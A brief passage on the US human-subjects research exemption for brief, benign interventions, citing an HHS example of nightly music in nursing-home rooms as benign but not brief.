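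It would also fall outside the American exemption for brief, harmless studies, which covers interventions of up to a few hours on a single day. Under HHS guidance, for example, playing music in nursing-home rooms every night for two weeks is benign but not brief.
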